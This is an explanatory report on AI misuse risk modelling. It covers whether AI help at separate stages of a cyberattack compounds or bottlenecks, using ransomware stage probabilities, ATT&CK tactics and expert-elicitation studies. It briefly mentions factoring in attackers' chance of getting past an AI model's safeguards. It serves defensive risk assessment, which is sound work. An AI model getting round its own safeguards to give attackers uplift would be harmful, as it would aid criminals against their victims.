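# Whether AI Help at Separate Stages of a Cyberattack Compounds or Stops at a Bottleneck

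## Attack stages, uplift and the three ways to combine them

A cyberattack on an organisation usually involves several steps. In a typical ransomware attack, criminals break into a company's network, move from the first computer to the ones that matter, copy the valuable files, encrypt the originals, and then demand money for the key and for keeping the copies private. Any of these steps can fail, and if one does, the criminals usually get nothing.

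AI developers and government institutes often test AI models on one step of a cyberattack at a time. Suppose a test shows that a model doubles an attacker's chance of breaking in. The number of companies that pay a ransom might also double. It might hardly change, because something other than breaking in was limiting the criminals. Or it might stay the same because criminals who found breaking in hard were already buying access from someone else. The result depends on how the steps combine, which can't be learned from testing one step alone.

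### Dividing an attack into stages

The practice of dividing an attack into steps comes from military targeting. US doctrine lists six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls the sequence a kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, adapted it to network intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They write that it is called a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". Their version has seven phases. In reconnaissance, the attacker chooses and researches a target. Weaponization packs a malicious program together with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Delivery gets the package to the victim, exploitation sets it off, and installation leaves a lasting back door. Command and control is the connection through which the intruder then steers the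 machine. The last phase is "actions on objectives", which for the intruders they had in mind usually meant stealing data.

Those intruders were patient espionage groups, and the kill chain was a tool for defending against them. It let a security team list what it could detect or block in each phase and find the gaps. One working countermeasure anywhere in the chain stops an attempt, but the attacker then adjusts and tries again. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a campaign of three attempts over seven months, in which the attackers changed their delivery method between December and March but reused the same exploit. Because the chain describes a single attempt, the odds that one attempt succeeds differ from the odds that a campaign does.

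The other standard list is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on it began in 2013 within a project on detecting intruders already inside a network. ATT&CK sorts attackers' actions into tactics, which are goals such as stealing passwords, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first public version had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, nearly all about stealing information. MITRE added a tactic for damage and disruption, called Impact, only in 2019, partly in response to the rise of targeted ransomware.

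Much writing on AI and cyberattacks refers to 14 ATT&CK tactics, but there are now 15. MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026) and still listed 15 tactics that October (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). The tactics are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Lateral movement is spreading from one machine to others in the same network, and exfiltration is getting stolen data out. Neither ATT&CK nor the kill chain has a separate stage for negotiating a ransom and getting paid.

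Real attacks do not follow either list exactly. MITRE describes its tactics as unordered and notes that one intrusion may not include all of them. In 2017, Paul Pols merged the two schemes into a "unified kill chain", which has 18 stages by Microsoft's count. According to Pols's summary, the case studies contradict the assumption that attackers must pass through every phase in a fixed order. Attackers can bypass a phase along with any defences the victim had put there. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p was once known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' files, but it now increasingly skips the encryption.

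A calculation should not treat a step that attackers can skip as one they must pass. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, handle this scenario by scenario. They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Where an attacker uses a tactic several times, as often happens with lateral movement, they ask experts for a single probability of success across all the uses. A stage is therefore a necessary part of an attack along one chosen route, and a different route can have different stages. This makes the model somewhat less realistic, because each stage either succeeds or fails, which leaves out partial theft and steps that help but aren't necessary.

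### How testers measure a stage

Many of the results for single stages come from capture-the-flag tasks. In these tasks, the player connects to a deliberately vulnerable server and scores by finding a string of text, the flag, hidden on it (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute). Marking is easy because a computer only has to compare two strings. Public tasks also allow comparison with humans, because people have already competed on them. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 tasks, grades difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed.

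The drawbacks Ghanem lists include tasks that run only on Linux servers, networks of a handful of machines that can all reach each other, very few false trails, and almost never a defender watching for intruders. Scoring is also all or nothing, so an agent that completed nine tenths of a task gets the same score as one that never started, and telling them apart requires reading the logs.

A cyber range is a more realistic simulated network, with firewalls between its parts, several operating systems and working security monitoring. The person or AI agent in it has to explore, backtrack, and use what they learn in one part of the network in another. Testers can check whether an effect occurred, such as data leaving the network, as well as whether the agent found a string. But a range may still cover only part of an attack. When Ghanem spoke in February 2025, the institute's ranges started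 after the attacker had just gained initial access, so success rates from them apply only to attackers who are already inside the network.

Both kinds of test measure what a model can do, while uplift trials measure how much it helps people by comparing participants who have AI access with others who attempt the same tasks without it.

### Uplift and its units

Uplift is how much AI changes the success, cost or number of attacks from a baseline in which attackers have no useful AI help. Murray and colleagues define this baseline as a world where any AI that attackers have cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. They estimate it mostly from figures for the two or three years before criminals widely used AI, and note that as late as May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks.

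This baseline gets harder to estimate over time. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its recorded campaigns, so current crime figures already include some AI help. Analysts now have to use older data to estimate what crime would look like without AI, but defences, ransom sizes and police pressure have since changed for other reasons.

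AI can change an attack's chance of success, cost or duration, or the number of attacks. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without its unit.

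Suppose a criminal group spends 100 hours and $10,000 on each attack. Half the money goes on wages, at $50 an hour, and half on renting software and servers. Writing deceptive emails takes ten of the hours, and a chatbot cuts that to one, a tenfold uplift in time at that stage. The whole attack now takes 91 hours, a saving of 9%, and costs $9,550, a saving of 4.5%. The same staff can launch about 10% more attacks. If the chatbot's emails are exactly as convincing as the old ones, each attack is no more likely to succeed than before, even though the group writes its emails ten times faster.

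### From one attack to a year's harm

To get from a single attack to the damage that a type of attack does in a year, Murray and colleagues use four factors:

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, the harm slightly more than doubles, to about $20.7 million, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A study that measured only the chance of success would show a 20% increase.

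Two of their measures follow from the formula. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the baseline chance, or 1.2 in the example. Volume uplift is actors times attempts with AI, divided by the same product at baseline, or 1.44. They also discuss target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, but they have no simple equation for it. It would presumably appear partly as more damage per success and partly as a lower chance of success, and these effects could offset each other.

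Deciding which factor a stage belongs to takes some judgement. An attacker who cannot complete the preparations never launches the attack, so Murray and colleagues sometimes treat reconnaissance and resource development as certain to succeed and count failures there as fewer attempts. Better reconnaissance can then raise the number of attacks as well as their success rate. The factors also influence one another, because a type of attack that succeeds more often is likely to attract more criminals. Across the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, no single factor accounted for most of the change that AI brought. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the estimates came from a language model playing the part of cybersecurity experts.

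### Three combining rules

An attempt's chance of success depends on the chance of getting through each stage. In a hypothetical three-stage attack, attackers break in 40% of the time. Those who break in spread through the network 50% of the time, and those who do both get paid 10% of the time.

Under the multiplicative model, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of each stage's chance of success, given success at the earlier stages. Here that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. Doubling any one of the three chances doubles the result.

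Under the weakest-link model, the overall chance of success equals the chance at the stage where the attacker is least likely to succeed. In this attack, that stage is getting paid, at 10%. Doubling that chance would double the overall chance, which would stay the same if the attacker only became twice as likely to break in.

Under the substitution model, the attacker can replace a weak input with a stronger or purchased one, or take a route that avoids the stage. For example, if a broker sells access that works 80% of the time, the attacker buys it, and the chance of success becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%. An AI model that raises the success rate of the attacker's own break-ins from 40% to 80% then saves the broker's fee but adds no successes. A gain at a stage with no substitute still raises the overall chance of success by the same factor.

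| Rule | Without AI | AI doubles the attacker's own chance of breaking in | AI doubles the chance of getting paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Weakest link | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Substitution | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The useful comparison is within each row, since the starting figures differ only because the rules do. The 10% for the weakest link is best read as a ceiling, because an attack that needs all three stages cannot succeed more often than the hardest stage does. The weakest-link model fits better when stages have capacities instead of probabilities. For example, a gang that can break into 100 companies a month but has negotiators for only 10 will still extort only 10 if its hackers improve.

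In that gang the negotiators are a bottleneck in the strict sense, because gains elsewhere change little until that stage improves. Rodriguez and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any stage that poses significant hurdles for the attacker, judged by time, effort, knowledge and how well the work scales. A stage can be a bottleneck in this looser sense without being one in the strict sense. Getting paid is by far the hardest stage in the invented attack, but under the multiplicative model it is not a strict bottleneck, because doubling the chance of breaking in still doubles the number of successes.

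The rules can also work together in one attack. Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of success across tactics, but where a tactic offers alternative techniques, they distinguish an attacker who can try all of them from one who must choose. In the invented attack, an attacker with time to both buy access and attempt a break-in gets in 88% of the time (0.8 + 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4), if the two attempts are independent. Doubling the break-in's chance of success from 40% to 80% raises that to 96%, and raises end-to-end success from 4.4% to 4.8%. The same improvement adds nothing for an attacker who can try only one of the two.

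## Multiplying the chances of success at each stage

The multiplicative model follows from the definition of conditional probability. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to attack small firms. They get in 600 times, and in half of those cases they then manage to run their malicious program. That leaves 300 attempts, and 300 out of 1,000 is 0.6 × 0.5. A third stage multiplies the result again, by the share of those 300 attempts that get through it. For any number of stages, the chain rule of probability gives

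P(passing all n stages) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stages 1 to n − 1)

where the vertical bar means "given success at". The left-hand side is the chance of end-to-end success.

This rule holds exactly, whether or not the stages influence one another, as long as each probability after the first describes attackers who have already passed the earlier stages. Analysts often lack those conditional probabilities and instead multiply probabilities measured separately for each stage, which assumes that the stages are independent.

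Now let AI change the chance of success at stage i from pᵢ to pᵢ′. Dividing the product with AI by the baseline product gives

uplift in end-to-end success = (p₁′ / p₁) × (p₂′ / p₂) × … × (pₙ′ / pₙ)

Each ratio is the uplift in success at one stage, so two stages with a ratio of 1.5 each multiply the chance of passing both by 2.25. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so the uplift at a stage cannot exceed 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the success rate without AI. AI can at most double the success rate at a stage that attackers already pass half the time, and a rate of 90% can rise to at most 100%, a relative increase of about 11%.

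### Ransomware against a small firm

Murray and colleagues set out the baseline in full for one of their nine scenarios. In it, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources works as a ransomware affiliate. The gang attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, then steals and encrypts their files. The table gives the baseline estimates for each stage, along with the highest uplift the stage allows.

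| Stage | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile | Highest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% | 1.67× |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 20–90% | 2.00× |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 25–90% | 1.43× |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | 70–95% | 1.18× |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% | 1.54× |
| Collection (gathering valuable files) | 90% | 75–95% | 1.11× |
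| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% | 1.11× |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | 1.18× |
| Encryption | 80% | 60–90% | 1.25× |
| Payment | 30% | 15–50% | 3.33× |

Multiplying the most likely chances of success at the nine technical stages, from initial access to encryption, gives a 6.4% chance of completing all nine. Including the chance that the victim pays lowers this to 1.9%, or about one attempt in 52, although each stage alone is much more likely to succeed than that.

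Small gains at every stage multiply into a large overall gain. If AI improves the success rate of each of the nine technical stages by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example), technical success rises to 2.36 times the baseline. An evaluator assessing each stage separately might well call those gains negligible. Raising the four easiest stages (collection, command and control, discovery and exfiltration) to 100% achieves less, at 1.71 times the baseline, while raising execution alone to 100% doubles technical success.

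The maximum uplift is about 15.6 times, reached if attackers never fail at any technical stage. They would then get paid in 30% of attempts, unless AI also changed how often victims pay.

Unlike a relative gain, a gain in percentage points raises overall success more at stages with a lower starting success rate. Adding ten points to execution multiplies overall success by 1.2, while adding ten points to collection multiplies it by 1.11. If AI halved the chance of failure at every technical stage, overall success would reach 29%, or 4.6 times the baseline. An uplift figure for a stage therefore needs to include the starting success rate as well as the unit.

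The stage probabilities are informed guesses. Murray and colleagues found no statistics on how often attempts to exploit a given software flaw succeed, and their 60% for initial access is a judgement. For lateral movement, they drew partly on a report that 34% of British businesses keep a backup physically cut off from the internet. For encryption, they used a claim that 58% of backups fail during recovery. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the whole model, but the ranges remain wide. The product is 0.1% with every technical stage at its 5th percentile and 43% with every one at its 95th. Independent errors would rarely produce either extreme, but a shared mistake, such as overrating how well small firms defend themselves, could push many of the estimates in the same direction.

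The estimated annual harm is $102 million, based on 10 gangs each making 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance of technical success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. The damage figure combines $650,000 in recovery costs with an expected ransom of $165,000, which assumes a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. Victims bear the recovery costs whether or not they pay, so doubling the payment rate would double the gangs' income but raise the estimated harm by only 20%. The chance of payment belongs in the product when estimating how often the criminals succeed, because they need to be paid, but most of the victim's loss doesn't depend on it.

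The paper also compares its result with known crime revenue. If every ransomware affiliate earned as much per person as the modelled gangs, total ransoms would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure of 200 attempts a year comes partly from dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. That calculation gave 350 attempts, which the paper then weighed against a lower estimate based on the gang's working time. Using the paper's own success rate of 6.4% would have given about 550. Success rates and attempt counts are hard to estimate separately because criminals boast about their victims and rarely publish their failures.

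### From benchmark scores to stage probabilities

To add AI to this baseline, the authors needed to know how likely each stage is to succeed when the attacker has an AI model of a given ability. Nobody has measured this for most stages, so they asked experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in the companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that the nuclear industry also relies on structured expert judgement where historical data are scarce. The authors identified bottlenecks by likelihood of success, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues had counted any step that takes at least a tenth of an attack's resources. The two measures can identify different bottlenecks. For example, a step that takes few resources but often fails is a bottleneck only by likelihood, and the reverse is true of a slow step that nearly always works.

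The authors measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench is the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. BountyBench tests whether an AI agent can detect, exploit or patch real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to find security holes. The authors used its results on detection, the hardest of the three. They applied BountyBench to the stages of initial access, execution and privilege escalation, and Cybench to lateral movement, encryption and payment.

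The experts then estimated how likely the gang would be to succeed at a given stage if an AI model could solve every task up to and including a particular one. This required ranking the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, the researchers used the time taken by the fastest human team. BountyBench has no such measure, so they combined four rankings produced by a language model and had an expert check part of the result.

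The conversion was rough because real AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. When the simulations were run in October 2025, the best agent on BountyBench had detected five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the conversion treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. An expert's answer about the imagined agent may therefore not apply to the real one.

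Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the authors approached made estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters and then estimated again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. To save effort, the authors did not ask about factors with a baseline of 85% or more. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which generated estimates in the roles of five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. The model also generated estimates for the small-firm scenario so that the authors could compare them with the human experts' estimates.

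The experts estimated the chance of success at each stage given success at the stage listed just before it, rather than at all the earlier ones. The paper argues that this gives the same product because failure at any stage ends the attack. That is right if attackers must pass the stages in the order listed. Real attacks are less orderly. For example, intruders need command and control while they move through a network, but the table lists it after lateral movement. The product is then correct only if the experts imagine an attacker who has already passed every stage listed above the one they are estimating.

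Where a stage involves several techniques, an OR node joins them if the attacker can try them all, a CHOICE node if the attacker must pick one, and an AND node if the attack needs every one. With two independent techniques that each work 60% of the time, the OR node gives an 84% chance of success, the CHOICE node 60% and the AND node 36%. The small-firm scenario splits only the final ATT&CK tactic, Impact, into encryption and extortion.

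The last step was Monte Carlo sampling, which carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. The authors fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answer. They then drew one value for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times (100,000 in the ransomware scenario). Each round drew all its values from a single expert's distributions, to preserve any tendency for an expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once.

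The paper's totals come from sampling whole distributions, so they differ from simple products of the most likely values. With AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values for all ten stages multiply to 3.7%, while the sampled chance of success peaks at 1.6%, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.4% to 15%. Multiplying uncertain numbers produces a lopsided distribution, because one low draw can make the whole product small, and its peak can sit well below the product of the separate peaks. Comparing results across the two methods can therefore be very misleading. For example, the sampled annual damage with late-2025 AI peaks at $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million product of the baseline's most likely values. This is not evidence that AI adds nothing, because the two figures are different kinds of quantity.

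### Estimated uplift in the nine scenarios

The scenarios range from diversion of invoice payments by an amateur to theft of missile designs by a leading state's hackers. Those in between include data theft with purchased passwords, a broker who steals and sells access, and a syndicate that floods websites with traffic until they fail. Ransomware and sabotage of electricity networks each appear twice, once with a small target and once with a large one.

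In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that AI of late 2025 raises expected annual harm above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in the amateur's invoice fraud, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's help with writing personalised emails and researching their recipients. Attack success rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The number of attacks rose most in invoice fraud and data theft. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

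The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets criminals move up to bigger victims. The ransomware estimates gave little sign of this. More gangs attacked small firms, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For electricity networks, the number of attackers targeting large operators grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but their successes grew more slowly.

The small-firm ransomware scenario shows how these totals arise. The table below gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the six stages they re-estimated. The last column is for a hypothetical AI model that solves nearly every task in both benchmarks.

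| Stage | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves nearly all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encryption | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Payment | 30% | 34% | 30% |

The largest gain from late-2025 AI is 22%, at execution, but together the gains at the five technical stages multiply the chance of success by 1.63. With the stronger AI, the figure is 2.07. Two of the stage values fall as the AI improves, which makes little sense, because the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues found similar reversals elsewhere in the simulated estimates. They suggest that the language model's estimates may have reflected how relevant a task looked instead of how hard it was.

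The simulated experts' estimates of the stage probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and by no more than 15%. But the uplifts are also small. Late-2025 AI adds 3% at encryption, 8% at lateral movement and 9% at privilege escalation, so a 6% error could erase one of these uplifts or double it. Five 6% errors in the same direction would change the product of the stage probabilities by a third.

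The disagreement over quantities was far larger. For factors such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' figures were as much as 70% below the humans'. Multiplying the factors compounds errors just as it compounds uplift. If the human figure is 3.3 times the simulated one for two factors, the totals differ elevenfold. In the small-firm scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was larger than the simulated experts', in some comparisons by more than an order of magnitude. Part of that gap arose because a few very high values pulled the humans' average for total harm above the middle half of their own distribution.

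The human estimates also have flaws, so they are not a reliable standard for judging the simulated ones. One of the nine experts gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates lay far from the group's average should, in principle, have reported wider ranges. Some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average. The comparison shows that the size of the increase in harm is very uncertain. It gives somewhat more support to the stage probabilities, on which the human and simulated experts roughly agreed.

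### Dividing up the uplift with logarithms

When several stages have improved, the share of the overall gain that subtraction assigns to each one depends on the order in which the improvements are counted. Suppose an attack has two stages, each with a 50% chance of success. Perfecting the first stage raises the overall chance from 25% to 50%, and then perfecting the second raises it to 100%. The second improvement looks twice as large as the first, but it would look half as large if it were counted first.

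Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of harm. The logarithm of a product is a sum,

log(total uplift) = log(uplift at stage 1) + log(uplift at stage 2) + …

so the order no longer matters, and each stage's contribution is the logarithm of its own uplift. In the example, each stage contributes log 2 and gets half the credit.

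For the most likely late-2025 AI values in the table above, this calculation attributes 41% of the uplift in technical success to execution, 20% to initial access, 17% to privilege escalation, 16% to lateral movement and 6% to encryption. The paper's own shares differ because they are based on averages instead of most likely values. The paper also divides each contribution by the sum of the contributions' absolute values, so a factor that got worse can have a negative share.

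The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require more servers and staff. Five ATT&CK tactics mattered most to the chance of success: execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied widely, and initial access had a negative share in some scenarios.

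In the small-firm scenario, those five stages are exactly the technical tactics that the experts had to re-estimate, so no other stage could have made the list. The other four started at 85% or more and were kept at their baseline. This omits little for any one stage, since a success rate of 85% can improve by at most a factor of 1.18. But perfecting all four would multiply overall success by 1.71, which is more than the 1.63 estimated for the five stages together. The attribution therefore shows which of the re-estimated stages improved most, but not whether AI also helps with the easy ones.

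Shares of uplift are also easy to confuse with shares of difficulty. Payment is the hardest stage in the baseline, accounting for 30% of the sum of log(1/p) across all ten stages. That share measures how much room payment has to improve, but payment contributes to uplift only if AI raises the payment rate.

### Why estimated risk fell in two scenarios

For espionage by a leading state and for ransomware against large firms, the estimated harm with late-2025 AI was lower than the baseline. The simulated experts explained this partly by saying that a skilled team already has methods that work, and an AI tool that makes mistakes or gives misleading advice could slow it down. They acknowledged that the best state hackers would probably limit this problem, but small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large reduction.

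The other cause was statistical. The baseline ranges were often wide and skewed towards high values, while the language model tended to return narrow, symmetrical ones. Narrowing a skewed range in this way lowers its average even when the most likely value stays the same. The distribution used for quantities such as the number of attackers has an average of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 40 gangs with a most likely value of 10, which gives an average of 13.5. If the estimate with AI runs from 5 to 15 with the same most likely value, the average is 10. The estimated number of gangs has dropped by 26%, even though no one assumed that AI would deter any of them. The same drop in all four factors of annual harm would cut the total by 70%.

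The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI holds back elite attackers. The same effect probably lowered the estimates in scenarios where total harm rose, because Murray and colleagues report negative contributions from individual factors in data theft, access brokering and website flooding. People who reuse these models could reduce the problem by changing only the most likely value and keeping the baseline's width and skew, unless an expert gives a reason to change them.

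### Testing the method against its limits

Leaving out partial success affects the count of successful attacks. In the small-firm scenario, about 8% of attempts get as far as stealing the data, and a fifth of those then fail at encryption. The model counts these attempts, 1.6% of the total, as failures, although many gangs would still threaten to publish the files and demand money. Partial results can also affect later stages, for instance when a clumsy break-in leaves traces that make detection more likely. The authors acknowledge both problems but kept the simple version because each extra outcome would need its own estimates.

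The two benchmarks are a more serious weakness because neither tests deception or negotiation, yet the largest estimated uplift was for invoice fraud, which depends on deceiving people. The authors based the payment estimates on Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, and they reasoned that stronger encryption might influence negotiations. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this stage. The human experts disagreed about payment more than about almost any other stage, and many saw no way to infer it from hacking tasks.

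The benchmarks are also becoming outdated. The late-2025 estimates rely on a Cybench score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a BountyBench score of 12.5% for an agent built on OpenAI's o3. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the estimates for AI that solves nearly all the tasks are probably a better guide to late 2026. But the method gives the same estimate to any two models that solve every task, even if they would perform very differently in a real network.

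Murray and colleagues assume that defenders do not respond, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner. This may well be true of attacks on small firms. But small defensive improvements also multiply across stages. If AI improves each of the nine technical stages by 10% and better defences then reduce each by 5%, the uplift falls from 2.36 to 1.49, which removes most of the gain. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model, and suggest adding the chance of getting past its safeguards as a further factor.

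*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the study, returns to these problems after a workshop with 22 experts. It concedes that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this is "rarely justified" because an AI model that is good at one stage is likely to be good at others. Estimating how the parameters are related adds work, since ten parameters form 45 pairs. The paper says that a risk model could also include defensive responses that change over time, but only by adding more uncertain numbers. The alternative is to keep each risk model simple and replace it often, but the workshop's participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

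One response to the shortage of good parameters is the network of linked probabilities proposed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Jackson and colleagues describe it as representing the wider system instead of one attack chain and including defensive measures directly. It handles dependence between stages better than estimating each stage separately, but it needs more estimates as it grows. In its standard form, it also cannot represent feedback, such as criminals launching more attacks because earlier ones paid well.

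Researchers could also skip the stages and ask experts directly how much damage a new AI model will cause in a year. An expert answering that question can allow for defenders' reactions, changes in profitability and anything else the stage-by-stage model omits. But two experts may have quite different attacks in mind, and nobody can see which stage they disagree about. Narrow questions expose those differences, but the modellers then decide how to combine the answers, and experts who agree about every stage may disagree with that decision without anyone noticing. Asking both kinds of question would at least reveal when the answers are incompatible.

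Jackson and colleagues are also cautious about simulated experts. They consider the estimates coherent and plausible in direction, but say that nobody has shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also circular. They recommend combining several imperfect models, because models that produce very different damage figures may still identify the same protective measure as the most helpful. For ransomware, it is reasonable to use the stage estimates to compare protective measures in this way. It is less reasonable to rely on the dollar totals, and Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

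A real test would compare predictions with recorded harm. The companion paper gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage, which would need revision if yearly losses showed no such rise. But Jackson and colleagues point out that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause, and that incident records rarely show what AI contributed. Attacks without AI are also becoming harder to identify. The researchers conclude that reliable estimates of uplift may eventually require experiments with recruited participants, because the crime figures will no longer contain a baseline.

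## Linked stages, repeated attempts and detection

The experts in the small-firm study estimated the chance of success at each stage for an attacker who had already passed the previous one. Tests of AI models rarely produce such figures. One test measures the success rate for break-ins and another for spreading through a network, often on different machines, so the results don't show how often an attacker who breaks in would also manage to spread. Multiplying the two rates can put the chance of doing both several times too low or too high.

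### What separate scores leave open

Suppose an attacker can break into 60 of 100 firms and, if already inside, could spread through the networks of 50 of the 100. If all 50 are among the 60, the attacker gets through both stages at 50 firms. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, the attacker gets through both at only 10. If the stages are independent, the number is 30. The scores for the separate stages are 60% and 50% in all three cases, so they don't determine how often the attacker gets through both.

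For n stages with separately measured success rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(passing all n stages) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

End-to-end success cannot be more likely than success at the hardest stage, because every attempt that passes all the stages also passes that one. The two are equally likely when the targets that fail to stop the attack at the hardest stage also fail to stop it at all the others. People who judge a detailed story likelier than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy. In the example from Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, Kamala Harris becoming president after Joe Biden's removal from office cannot be likelier than Harris becoming president by any means.

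If ten stages each fail 5% of the time, end-to-end success lies between 50% and 95%. The lower limit applies when no two stages fail on the same attempt, so their failure rates add up to 50%. If the stages fail independently, success is about 60%. The same arithmetic applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim.

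The limits are much wider when the stages are harder. If we treat the baseline estimates for the nine technical stages of the ransomware attack on a small firm as separately measured scores, the failure rates add up to 225%. That is more than enough for every attempt to fail at some stage, so the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is 50%, the success rate at execution. Assuming the stages are independent gives 6.4%, but the separate scores give no reason to prefer that figure to any other between 0 and 50%.

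Testers could narrow the range by running two stages on the same targets. If they broke into 60 of the 100 firms and then spread through the network at 45 of those, they would know that an attacker who breaks in spreads through the network 75% of the time, and that a longer attack that includes both stages could succeed at most 45% of the time.

### Easy and hard targets

Companies that neglect one kind of security probably neglect others too. Suppose half of all targets are soft and half are hard, and attackers pass each of three stages 90% of the time against soft targets and 10% of the time against hard ones. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But attackers get through all three stages at 72.9% of soft targets and 0.1% of hard ones, so they succeed against 36.5% of targets overall, almost three times the 12.5% estimate.

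The chain rule still works here if the analyst uses the probability of passing each stage given success at the earlier ones. Attackers pass the first stage half the time, and 90% of the targets where they succeed are soft. Their chance of passing the second stage is therefore 82%, and if they pass that, their chance of passing the third is 89%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 and 0.89 gives a 36.5% chance of passing all three.

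A mix of hard and soft targets also distorts estimates of uplift. Suppose AI raises success at every stage from 10% to 30% against hard targets but doesn't change it against soft ones. Average success at each stage rises from 50% to 60%, so the product of the averages rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, an apparent uplift of 1.73 times. True end-to-end success rises only from 36.5% to 37.8%, because even with AI, attackers succeed at every stage against fewer than 3% of hard targets. Multiplying the averages here understates how often attacks succeed and greatly overstates how much AI helps. If AI instead raised success against soft targets to 100%, the two methods would give similar uplifts, 1.33 times from the averages and 1.37 times from true end-to-end success.

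Stages can also be linked through the attacker, since a skilled gang or a capable AI model tends to do well at all of them. Steps within a single stage can be linked too. Murray and colleagues point out that an intruder who has found one way to move between machines may reuse it, which makes later moves more likely to work. Three independent moves with a 65% chance each would all succeed 27% of the time, but this rises to 65% if a method that works once always works again.

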